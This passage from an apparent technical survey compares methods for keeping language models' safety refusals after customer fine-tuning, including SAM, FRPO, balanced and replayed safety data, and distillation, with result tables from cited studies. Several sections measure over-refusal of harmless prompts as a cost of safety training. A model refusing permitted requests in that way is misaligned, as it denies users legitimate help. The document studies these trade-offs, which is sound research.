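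On Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the refusal rate on reworded harmful prompts from 22.1% to 46.7% and lowered refusals of difficult harmless requests from 25.7% to 17.4%. Both terms were necessary. With only the variance term, the model refused 74.5% of the difficult harmless requests, and with only the margin term, 48.7%. Ordinary training on the same rewritten requests led the model to refuse more of the harmful prompts (63.6%), but also 69.7% of the harmless ones. The result was less favourable on Llama-3.1-8B, where refusals of reworded harmful prompts rose from 30.5% to 42.2%, but refusals of difficult harmless requests also rose, from 30.9% to 38.9%. Wu and colleagues tested resistance to disguised requests and did not fine-tune the models on another task afterwards, so these gains might not survive a customer's later fine-tuning.

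## Taking the worst case over later models instead of over groups

Chen and colleagues had to run a trial fine-tuning to find their groups, but a customer's task might remove different refusals than the trial did. A developer who can't identify the groups can instead take the worst case over the models that later training might produce. The aim is a model that stays safe after any small change a customer's training might make. Some methods measure the size of a change by how far the weights move, and others by how much the model's answers change.

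### Worst cases over the weights

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is the standard method based on weights. For a loss $L$, it solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert \leq \rho}\; L(\theta + \epsilon).$$

At each step, it shifts the weights in the worst direction, as Vulnerability-Aware Alignment does, but for the whole loss instead of one group's. It computes the gradient at the shifted weights and applies it to the original ones. This steers training away from "sharp" solutions, where a small change in the weights raises the loss steeply.

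Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) protects what a model learned earlier. As with fragile refusals, later changes to the weights should do less damage where the loss has less curvature. They continued pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model with and without SAM, then fine-tuned both versions. SAM reduced forgetting by 31% and 22% after two kinds of maths training and by 35% after training on general instructions, but did not reduce it after training on music data. The SAM model scored slightly lower before fine-tuning (42.9 against 43.2), so its later advantage did not come from a better start. SAM roughly doubles the computation per step. The tests covered general abilities, not refusals.

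Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, did measure refusals, but they used a variant called adaptive SAM during the downstream fine-tuning, where it flattens the loss on the customer's task. They gave two models extra safety training until neither answered any of the harmful test prompts, then fine-tuned them on Alpaca. They also tried LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. These were the shares of harmful answers afterwards:

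| Model | Fine-tuning method | 100 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adaptive SAM | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 67.5% | 57.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Adaptive SAM | 24.5% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | 2.5% | 16.7% |

With more data, the benefit of adaptive SAM fell from 43 to 23 points for Qwen but stayed at about 18 for Llama. LoRA worked better throughout. However, 5,000 examples of ordinary fine-tuning cut Llama's score on a four-option knowledge test from 63.1% to 27.6%, little better than guessing, so few customers would have kept the model.

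Two other methods change which weight shifts the training considers. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ShaPO, which perturbs only the 1% of neurons most closely linked to safety. It finds these neurons by training a simple classifier to separate safe from unsafe answers using the model's internal representations. On Llama-3-8B, the average rate of harmful answers over four unfamiliar test sets was 22.8% without perturbation, 21.0% with all neurons perturbed and 20.2% with only the selected ones, so selecting neurons lowered the rate by less than a point compared with perturbing them all. The full method reached 1.4%, but an existing loss designed for noisy preference data reached 2.1% without ShaPO.

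Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, use zeroth-order refinement, which considers the average over nearby weights instead of the worst case. It shifts the weights by a small random amount $\beta v$ in both directions and estimates the gradient from the difference in loss:

$$\frac{L(\theta + \beta v) - L(\theta - \beta v)}{2\beta}\, v.$$

They added ten such steps to 100 steps of ordinary safety training. When they stored Llama-3-8B's weights at 4-bit precision, the rate of harmful answers on one benchmark was 6.7%, compared with 9.0% without the extra steps. The scores are consistent with a test of 300 prompts, which would make the difference about seven answers. The extra steps made no difference when they added strong random noise to the weights. Neither paper's main experiments include fine-tuning on another task, so they provide little evidence about whether refusals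 would survive it.

Distance in the weights is also an awkward measure of how much a model has changed. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) discusses the known problem that rewriting a network's weights can change its measured flatness without changing its outputs. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by two weights, $a$ and $b$, gives identical outputs at $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$. But raising $b$ by 0.05 multiplies the output by 1.05 in the first case and by 1.5 in the second, so SAM would treat two equivalent models very differently.

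Flatness near the starting point may also fail to protect a model during a long fine-tuning run. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that fine-tuning can begin in directions that don't affect safety and then curve towards ones that do. In its analysis, the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time would multiply the damage by 16. One response is to start fine-tuning further from the unsafe region. *LoX* (2025) reports that moving a model's weights further in the direction of its safety training took it from a narrow safe region to a broad, flat one, where it stayed safe after fine-tuning on Alpaca or school maths.

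### Worst cases over behaviour

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, measure distance by the model's answers. Their method, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), applies when a developer trains refusals by reinforcement learning, with a reward $r(x,y)$ for giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Let $\pi$ be the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before this training, and $Q$ a model that someone might later make from $\pi$. The objective is

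$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{Q}\; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

$$\text{where} \quad \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{KL}\big(Q(\cdot \mid x) \,\Vert\, \pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big] \leq \rho.$$

The developer chooses $\pi$ to keep the average reward high even for the worst $Q$ within a KL divergence of $\rho$. The $\beta$ term is the usual penalty for moving too far from the reference model.

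Training against every possible $Q$ would be hopeless if each one had to be built, but the inner problem has an exact solution. Replace the limit $\rho$ with a price $\lambda$ for each unit of divergence. The worst later model then minimises its reward plus $\lambda$ times its distance from $\pi$, and the answer is

$$Q(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi(y \mid x)\, e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

It gives the same answers as $\pi$, but gives the bad ones more often. Substituting this into the objective leaves a formula that involves only the model in training:

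$$J_\lambda(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\right] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The expression in brackets is the entropic risk from the discussion of tails, applied to the rewards of different answers to one prompt.

Suppose a model gives four equally likely answers to a prompt, with rewards 1, 1, 1 and 0, and $\lambda = 0.2$. The average of $e^{-r/\lambda}$ is about 0.255, which gives a score of 0.27. Four answers with a reward of 0.75 each have the same mean but score 0.75. The first score is lower because the worst later model would give the bad answer 98% of the time instead of 25%. Its expected reward would be only 0.02, and the other 0.25 of the score is the penalty for changing the model that much.

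A smaller $\lambda$ penalizes distance less and makes the objective more conservative. The uneven set of answers scores 0.07 at $\lambda = 0.05$, 0.64 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.73 at $\lambda = 5$. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the score approaches the mean of 0.75 and the method becomes ordinary GRPO.

### The change to GRPO

GRPO makes each sampled answer more or less likely in proportion to its advantage $A_i$, its reward minus the average for that prompt. If the model makes one update per batch of answers, FRPO in effect replaces $A_i$ with

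$$\lambda\left(1 - \frac{e^{-A_i/\lambda}}{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} e^{-A_j/\lambda}}\right),$$

where $G$ is the number of answers. For rewards of 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0, GRPO's values are 0.4, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.6. With $\lambda = 0.2$, FRPO's are about 0.20, 0.19, 0.14 and −0.53. GRPO discourages the mediocre answer, while FRPO concentrates on suppressing the worst one and encourages the other three almost equally.

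This needs no extra computation. The constant 1 in the brackets steadies the updates, and when Sabbaghi and colleagues left it out, the model's output became gibberish. They also correct for the bias from estimating a logarithm from only eight answers. Without this correction, training looked the same, but the model was less robust after later fine-tuning.

To choose $\lambda$, they approximate the score for large $\lambda$ as the mean reward minus the variance divided by $2\lambda$. The best value is then about $\sigma/\sqrt{2\rho}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward. With $\sigma = 0.07$ and $\rho$ between 0.02 and 0.3, this gives 0.09 to 0.35, which includes the 0.2 that worked best in their tests. However, those values of $\rho$ are averages per token, while the derivation limits the divergence summed over a whole answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, 0.1 per token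 is a total of about 10, and the formula would give a $\lambda$ of 0.016 instead of 0.16. The agreement therefore supports the theory less than it appears to, and a developer should expect to tune $\lambda$.

### Results after later training

Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral-v0.1-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones, many of which sound dangerous. They rewarded safe answers to the harmful prompts and helpful answers to the harmless ones, so a model that refused everything would score badly. They also trained matching models with GRPO, and kept all models at about the same distance from their starting points. They then trained the models further, either by fine-tuning on Alpaca or GSM8K (a set of school maths problems) or by reinforcement learning on UltraFeedback (a set of general requests).

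The paper gives the refusal rates only as curves, so the order of the methods is clearer than the size of the gaps between them. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the FRPO models refused more harmful prompts than the GRPO models and several Llama-3 models with other defences did. After GSM8K, FRPO also did better than GRPO, by a wider margin on Mistral than on Qwen, but one Llama-3 model trained to produce incoherent text in place of harmful content did better than FRPO. On UltraFeedback, a smaller $\lambda$ preserved more safety but made the answers slightly less helpful.

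The curves are also relevant to the third premise because they show whether a model lost safety more slowly or just started out safer, which the results for Vulnerability-Aware Alignment could not show. GRPO's safety reward was higher than FRPO's early in the Alpaca run but fell below it as the model moved further from its starting point, so FRPO's advantage came from losing safety more slowly.

A model can also keep its refusals by failing to learn the new task. For Mistral, these were the scores before and after training on GSM8K:

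| Test | GRPO | FRPO, $\lambda = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 48.4 → 55.5 | 48.7 → 56.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 54.9 → 54.1 | 55.2 → 54.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 34.4 → 38.0 | 36.6 → 37.0 |
| Code (HumanEval) | 32.3 → 24.4 | 31.1 → 24.4 |

The FRPO model learned as much maths as the GRPO model and lost about as much ability in other areas. By contrast, a model trained to resist harmful fine-tuning gave less harmful answers after fine-tuning on GSM8K mainly because its helpfulness had collapsed.

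The advantage held in 48 further fine-tuning runs on Mistral, which varied the learning rate, the number of epochs (one or two), and whether training updated all the weights or only those added by LoRA. Most runs stayed within a KL divergence of 0.3 per token from the starting model, and helpfulness collapsed beyond that distance. Sabbaghi and colleagues take this as evidence that a KL limit covers most fine-tuning that leaves a model useful. But all three downstream data sets were ordinary, so the limit might not cover harmful fine-tuning, which could drastically change a model's answers to harmful prompts while leaving it just as useful for everything else.

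FRPO also preserved safety better than GRPO combined with SAM after training on GSM8K, although adding SAM did improve on GRPO alone. This supports measuring distance by behaviour, but the comparison was not quite even, because FRPO was tested with many values of $\lambda$ while SAM was tested with the default radius from the pretraining work by Watts and colleagues. The paper notes that SAM is sensitive to this setting.

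The clearest figures come from an experiment without refusals, in which a maths model was trained to about 73% accuracy on competition problems and then fine-tuned to write code. Its maths accuracy fell to 42.3% if it was first trained with GRPO, but only to 64.5% with FRPO at $\lambda = 2$. Coding scores were almost the same (62.5 and 62.4). With FRPO, maths accuracy fell further at other values of $\lambda$, to 53.6% at 0.5 and 44.5% at 10. The best value was ten times the one for safety because the rewards varied about ten times as much, so a developer can't assume that a $\lambda$ chosen for one reward will suit another.

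### Why groups still matter

If safety held for every model within reach of later training, it might seem that a developer would no longer need groups. FRPO does not go that far, because it takes the worst case over answers to each prompt and then an ordinary average over prompts. The two models from the discussion of sampled answers show the difference: A complies with every harmful prompt a tenth of the time, and B complies with a tenth of the prompts all the time. If a safe answer earns 1 and a harmful one 0, then at $\lambda = 0.2$ the scores are:

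| Model | Average reward | FRPO score | Average reward on the worst tenth of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 |

GRPO's average reward is the same for both models, but FRPO scores B, the one with the neglected group, much higher. This is because cutting compliance on a prompt from 10% to zero raises that prompt's score by 0.55, while cutting it from 100% to 90% raises it by only 0.02. FRPO could therefore be worse than ordinary training for a rare kind of request that the model handles badly.

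The limit on how far later models can diverge is also an average over prompts. Sabbaghi and colleagues chose an average so that a customer's training could change the model a lot on prompts related to its task, but this also allows large changes on a few harmful prompts. Suppose a model complies with 5% of attempts on each of 1,000 prompts, and later training makes it always comply on 50 of them. The divergence is about 3 on each of those 50 prompts but only 0.15 on average, and the average reward falls by less than 0.05. Spreading the same divergence evenly would raise compliance to about 21% on every prompt and lower the average reward by 0.16. By this measure, a later model that has lost one whole kind of refusal is a mild case, so training against the worst average does little to prepare for it.

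In FRPO, as in GRPO, a prompt contributes nothing when all its sampled answers are equally good. If a harmful answer has a probability of 1%, a set of eight sampled answers will include one only about 8% of the time. For the well-learned refusals that Chen and colleagues saw disappear, the samples may therefore contain almost nothing to correct.

The two kinds of worst case can be combined. A developer who has groups could compute the FRPO score for each one and give more weight to the group with the lowest. Without groups, the developer could take the average over prompts inside the logarithm:

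$$-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

Models A and B would both score 0.45, so the objective would no longer favour failing the neglected group. But a harmless prompt mislabelled as harmful could dominate training, as mislabelled examples can with CVaR. Sabbaghi and colleagues tested neither combination and averaged refusal rates over each benchmark, so it is unknown whether the refusals FRPO preserved include the most fragile ones.

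## Whether balanced safety data does as well

Instead of using the worst-group objective, a developer could train in the ordinary way on safety data that covers every harm category evenly. This requires no adjusting of group weights during training and no trial fine-tuning. If it preserves refusals equally well, the more complicated methods are hard to justify.

### Balancing the groups in classifiers

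Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, made this case for classifiers. They compared group DRO with two ways of balancing the groups. Subsampling discards examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest one. Equal sampling keeps all the examples but draws from each group equally often. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. These were the worst-group accuracies:

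| Data set | ERM | Equal sampling | Subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 87.6% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 79.7% | 84.3% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 69.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |
| CivilComments | 61.3% | 72.0% | 71.8% | 69.9% |
| Average | 73.5% | 78.4% | 78.8% | 80.5% |

Subsampling came within 1.7 points of group DRO on average and took about an eighth of the time per epoch. On Waterbirds it used only 224 of the 4,795 training photographs. ERM did much better on Waterbirds and CelebA than it had in the Just Train Twice comparison, so careful tuning alone probably narrows the gap.

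MultiNLI is the exception, with group DRO 8.4 points ahead of the next best method. Subsampling leaves only 9,126 of its 206,175 sentence pairs. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the misleading words affect too little of this data set to justify discarding so much of it, and that group DRO can correct a mild problem more gently. On CivilComments, the other language task, both balancing methods were about 2 points ahead of group DRO. The results on the two language tasks conflict, so they don't clearly show which method would better preserve refusals.

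Subsampling was also much less sensitive to long training. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only models with weak regularization and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 10.3 points for group DRO and 12 for equal sampling, but by only 1.5 for subsampling. This fits the theorem of Zhai and colleagues, which covers reweighting examples but not removing them. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for a linear classifier, discarding data to balance the groups lowers worst-group error if extreme examples are common enough.

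### Retraining only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on the unbalanced data as usual, then discarded its last layer and trained a new one on a small balanced set, with the same number of examples from each group.

They had found that ordinary training teaches a network more than its worst-group accuracy suggests. One network, trained only on birds against matching backgrounds, had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on the usual Waterbirds test but scored 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network could recognise the birds, but its last layer relied too heavily on the background. Retraining that layer gave worst-group accuracies of 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA, 74.7% on MultiNLI and 70.1% on CivilComments. These were within 1.5 points of the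 published group DRO results, except on MultiNLI, where the accuracy was 3 points lower.

Later work found limits to this approach:

- Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, showed that a new last layer can do harm if its training data is unbalanced. They trained one on the representations of CLIP, a large pretrained image model, and worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 74.0% to 11.9%. On a set of animal photographs with balanced groups, it rose from 6.0% to 53.3%.
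- Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and found that the retrained models could still rely on misleading clues.
- Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that a network can discard useful information before the last layer. Retraining on features from all the layers improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

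Balancing and worst-group training can also be combined. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) applied group DRO to only the last layer, using examples that the rest of the network had not trained on. This made group DRO less sensitive to small groups and reduced the number of group labels it needed.

None of this work involved refusals, and the method does not carry over directly. A language model's last layer scores every possible next word, so retraining it on safety data alone could disturb all of the model's answers. The finding that a small, well-chosen dataset can bring out what a model has already learned may still apply. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that ten harmful prompts were enough to make reasoning models refuse, though the models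 then also refused many harmless prompts.

### Safety data balanced by category

The closest test of balanced safety data is *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, by Pham, Thalanki and colleagues. It builds on *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, by Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), which mixed between 100 and 2,000 randomly chosen safety examples into 20,000 examples from Alpaca. Adding 500 to 1,000 was enough to make the models much less harmful. Pham and colleagues asked whether choosing the safety examples more carefully would achieve more.

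Pham and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the same mixture, drawing safety examples from a pool of 2,483. A language model assigned each example to one or more harm categories, and the balanced samples took equally from each category. A classifier also sorted the examples by behaviour, since some answer a harmful request in a harmless way instead of refusing it, and a few contain a harmless request. In a preliminary test with 50 examples of each type, refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most, so a third set of samples contained only these, balanced by category.

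A scoring model rated the answers to 700 harmful prompts from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful). The average score was 2.37 with no safety examples.

| Safety examples added | Random | Balanced | Balanced, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 1.59 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 350 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
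| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Balance made the most difference at 150 examples, some at 250, and very little at other sizes. With 50 examples, each category gets only a few, perhaps too few to teach the model much however they are chosen. With 1,000, even a random sample should cover most categories well. A sample that large also contains 40% of the pool, so the random and balanced samples share many examples.

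The benefit looks smaller when measured in examples saved. Interpolating between the random results suggests that 150 balanced examples did about as well as 180 random ones, and that 150 balanced refusals did about as well as 205 random ones. A developer who can easily write another 50 safety examples gains little from balancing, but one who has to pay experts for each example might gain more.

Even at 150 examples, the margins for random (1.48 ± 0.11) and balanced samples (1.32 ± 0.06) just overlap. The main results also include no random sample of only refusals, so they do not show whether balance still helps when every example is a refusal. The test may also favour balance, since its 700 prompts cover 14 harm categories from the same source as the categories used for balancing. But a second benchmark gave a similar result at 150 examples, with unsafe answers to 27.4% of prompts after random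 sampling, 23.4% after balanced sampling and 20.4% with balanced refusals.

The abstract reports a larger effect, a 41% reduction in harm from 0.05% additional data. The only result that matches the 41% comes from 100 examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000, not 0.05%. That experiment used another selection method, which picked the refusals most similar to labelled examples of each category. The harm score fell from 2.37 with no safety data to 1.39, but the reduction was 24% compared with 100 random examples. The result comes from a single run, and the same method did slightly worse with 150 examples (1.44).

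The main experiments appear to use the pretrained version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training. If so, they measure how quickly a model learns to refuse rather than how well it keeps refusals it already had. A smaller experiment included two models that had already had safety training. With 100 examples, the score on Llama-3-Instruct was 0.70 for balanced refusals and 0.83 for a random sample. On Qwen2.5-Instruct, the scores were 0.97 and 1.09. All these scores are averages over the test prompts, so the worst category may have improved by more or less than the average.

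### The cost in over-refusal

Adding safety data also makes models refuse harmless requests. With 2,000 safety examples, the model trained by Bianchi and colleagues gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless prompts from *XSTest* (2023), such as a question about killing weeds. Pham and colleagues also saw over-refusal rise as they added examples, while the reduction in harm levelled off. *XSTest* attributes such refusals to models becoming too sensitive to particular words.

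The obvious counterweight is to add harmless prompts that look dangerous, paired with helpful answers. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) notes that the data of Bianchi and colleagues had no examples intended to prevent over-refusal. Alssum and colleagues did include them in their first stage of safety training. They then fine-tuned the model with a tenth of the data harmful and measured how many harmless prompts it refused:

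| Defence during fine-tuning | Film reviews | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Dark experience replay | 8.9% | 14.4% | 16.1% |
| Lisa | 8.5% | 18.0% | 23.5% |
| Learning without forgetting | 1.4% | 3.0% | 2.1% |

Dark experience replay and Lisa both reuse safety data during fine-tuning. Learning without forgetting instead keeps the model's internal representations of the customer's data close to what they were before. It caused little over-refusal and kept the harmful score below 5% in all three tasks, but on maths the score rose to 55.6% when the harmful share was increased to 20%. The harmless prompts may have come too early to help the replay methods, since Alssum and colleagues describe the examples stored for dark experience replay as harmful prompts with refusals. They did not train a version without the harmless prompts, so their results do not show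 how much those prompts helped.

They also found that less safety data worked nearly as well. Cutting the replayed examples from 250 to 50 raised the harmful score on maths by only a little over one point with either replay method. They did not measure whether using fewer examples reduced over-refusal.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, give the most detailed account of what replay costs. They fine-tuned two chat models on code, German summaries and science questions in turn, adding the same 500 safety examples to each task's 5,000. Of these, 350 were harmful prompts with refusals and 150 were harmless prompts with helpful answers. The models could learn from them in two ways. Ordinary replay trains the model to produce the written answers. Distillation trains it to keep the scores it gave each possible next word before fine-tuning.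 These were the average results over three task orders:

| Model | Method | Harmful score | Refusals, difficult harmless prompts | Refusals, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 13.0% | 4.8% |
| Mistral-7B | No safety data | 69.6% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Ordinary replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 28.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 7.9% |
| Mistral-7B | Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 17.3% |
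| Llama-3-8B | Before fine-tuning | 5.8% | 72.4% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | No safety data | 38.3% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary replay | 1.2% | 77.2% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | Distillation | 4.9% | 74.9% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Both | 1.4% | 72.3% | 10.5% |

Ordinary replay almost eliminated harmful answers, but Mistral then refused five times as many difficult harmless prompts as before, even though 30% of the replayed examples taught it to answer such prompts. Accuracy on the three tasks hardly differed between methods, so a customer who checked only accuracy would not notice the extra refusals. Distillation kept each model close to its original behaviour. This was of little use for Mistral, which originally answered half the harmful prompts, but it preserved Llama's low harmful score without increasing XSTest refusals. For a model that already refuses well, distillation may be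 a stronger alternative to worst-group training than balanced data is.

Using both forms of training on Mistral, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also raised the share of harmless examples in the safety data from 30% to 50%, keeping the total at 500. In the two task orders they tested, refusals of difficult harmless prompts fell from 58.8% to 48.0% and from 64.6% to 50.0%. The harmful score rose from 8.3% to 13.8% and from 6.7% to 7.9%. Raising the harmless share therefore only partly fixed the unnecessary refusals, and it made the model somewhat less safe. The change also removed 100 refusals from the safety data, which may explain some of both effects.

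Giving existing refusals more weight could increase over-refusal just as adding new ones can, because one refusal with ten times the usual weight counts as much in the training loss as ten copies of it. This can happen even if none of the upweighted examples is mislabelled. It applies to group DRO and tail objectives as well as to balanced data, and any comparison of them should use the same share of harmless prompts.

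### Fragile groups that cut across categories

Defenders of worst-group training can reply that a developer can only balance categories that somebody has named. In each of the ten topics in the earlier example, the fragile prompts were the 10% that were worded indirectly. A random sample of 150 examples would contain about 15 fragile prompts, and so would a sample balanced by topic.

Bianchi and colleagues found a real case of this when they trained models on the same harmful requests written either as questions ("How do I break into a house?") or as instructions to write a guide. Models trained on the questions complied with harmful instructions more often. Balancing the questions by topic, even perfectly, would not have fixed this. But balancing the formats helped, since a half-and-half mixture of questions and instructions did better than questions alone.

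Group DRO has the same limitation if its groups are harm categories. The reply therefore supports only methods that find their own groups, using the examples with the highest losses, a first model's errors or a trial fine-tuning run. Once such a method has found a fragile group, a developer could simply sample it as often as the rest, as *GR-SAP* does with difficult and easy prompts. Chen and colleagues got a poor result from fixed sampling, but they may not have used equal shares, so their result does not rule this out.

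Other work selects safety data by how the model responds to it. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a score computed from the model to choose 700 examples from 40,000. Training on these made reasoning models about as safe as much larger selections did, including 5,616 examples chosen by a language model acting as judge. This suggests that selecting examples by the model's own weaknesses can work better than relying on an outside judgement of them, although the experiment did not test a sample balanced by category or the effect of later fine-tuning.

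### An equal comparison

The published results cannot settle which approach is better. Pham and colleagues added safety examples during fine-tuning, while Chen and colleagues reorganised the safety training that came before it, and the two used different models and measures of harm. A fair experiment would start from one model and one pool of safety data, and vary the groups and the weighting separately:

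| Groups | Fixed equal shares | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harm categories | Balanced data | Ordinary group DRO |
| Fragile and robust examples from a rehearsal | Balanced rehearsal groups | Group DRO on rehearsal groups |

A fifth version would sample at random. All five would train on the same number of examples, with the same share of harmless prompts and the same perturbation of the weights, if any. The rehearsal uses extra computation, so the versions without one should get the same extra computation for longer training or more tuning. The experimenters would then fine-tune every model on several tasks unlike the rehearsal and measure over-refusal and the harmful score in each group.

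If the bottom row did better than the top, the rehearsal would be worth doing, even for a developer who never uses group DRO. To justify a worst-group objective, the right-hand column would have to do better than the left. The experiment should also run at several data sizes, because Pham and colleagues would have found almost no benefit from balance if they had tested only 50 or 500 examples.

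## Choosing and testing a model when the groups are unknown

All the methods described so far have settings to choose, such as when to stop training and how much extra weight to give hard examples. Developers usually train several versions and keep the one that does best on a validation set, a collection of examples held back from training. For worst-group methods, "best" normally means the highest worst-group accuracy, which developers can't calculate without group labels on the validation set. Many methods that train without group labels therefore still need them for choosing a model.

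### Labels used for tuning

Liu and colleagues measured how much this matters. They tuned Just Train Twice and two other methods twice, once for average accuracy on the validation set and once for worst-group accuracy. These were the worst-group accuracies on new examples:

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
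|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

All three did worse than ERM when they were tuned for average accuracy. ERM scored 72.6% and 47.2%, but it had the advantage of being tuned for worst-group accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that tuning for the average tends to select weaker regularization and longer training. Group DRO overfits under the same conditions.

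Tuning with group labels is still common. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) states that all the methods it compares use group information to select the final model. *ProME* (2026) trains its main network without group labels, but then uses labelled validation data to retrain the last layer, tune the settings and pick the final version. A developer who doesn't know which refusals are fragile can't do any of this, so published scores for such methods probably overstate the results that developer would get.

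### How few labels are enough

The validation set can be small. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds when Liu and colleagues cut the validation set to 119 photographs, but fell to 76.0% when they halved that. On CelebA, 993 photographs were enough. Nguyen and colleagues report that their method still worked with 5 to 20% of the usual validation labels. They had too few labels to set any aside for choosing a model, so they retrained the last layer on all of them and chose the model by its worst-group accuracy on those same examples. This was possible because a single layer with strong regularization overfits less.

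In *BARACK*, Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) used a few group labels for training as well as validation. They trained a classifier to predict the group of each unlabelled example, then ran group DRO with the predicted groups. With 32 labelled examples per group for training and another 32 for validation, worst-group accuracy was 89.6% on Waterbirds and 83.8% on CelebA. In the same tests, Just Train Twice scored 88.0% and 77.8%, and group DRO with every group label scored 90.9% and 89.3%. On CelebA, the classifier correctly identified only 85.9% of the examples in the group it predicted least accurately.

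Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, assume the worst assignment of the missing group labels that fits the known labels and the approximate size of each group. They chose this over guessing individual labels partly for privacy. If the true assignment is among those allowed, this loss is never lower than the true worst-group loss. With no labels and exact group sizes, the worst assignment puts the highest losses in the smallest group, which is the same as CVaR with $\alpha$ equal to that group's share. Each known label rules out some assignments and makes the objective less pessimistic. Sohoni and colleagues note that the method beats ERM but does substantially worse than methods that predict the labels.

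For refusals, these results suggest that labelling takes little work once a developer suspects which differences between prompts matter. Someone who thinks indirect wording makes refusals fragile could label a few dozen indirect and direct prompts in an afternoon. However, small validation sets make the worst-group score noisy. Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Shaky Prepend*, advise that tuning for overall loss is often more reliable when data is scarce. They and Liu and colleagues can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because tuning for the average biases the choice towards the wrong model, but a worst-group score from ten examples is so noisy that it picks a model almost at random.

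### Choosing with no group labels

A few methods use no group labels at any stage. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, first train a deliberately simple classifier on top of a pretrained network. Its predictions stand in for the missing labels, both in training and in choosing a model. On Waterbirds and CelebA, they kept the version with the highest value of

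$$\min_{y,\,b}\; \text{accuracy on validation examples with label } y \text{ and simple prediction } b.$$

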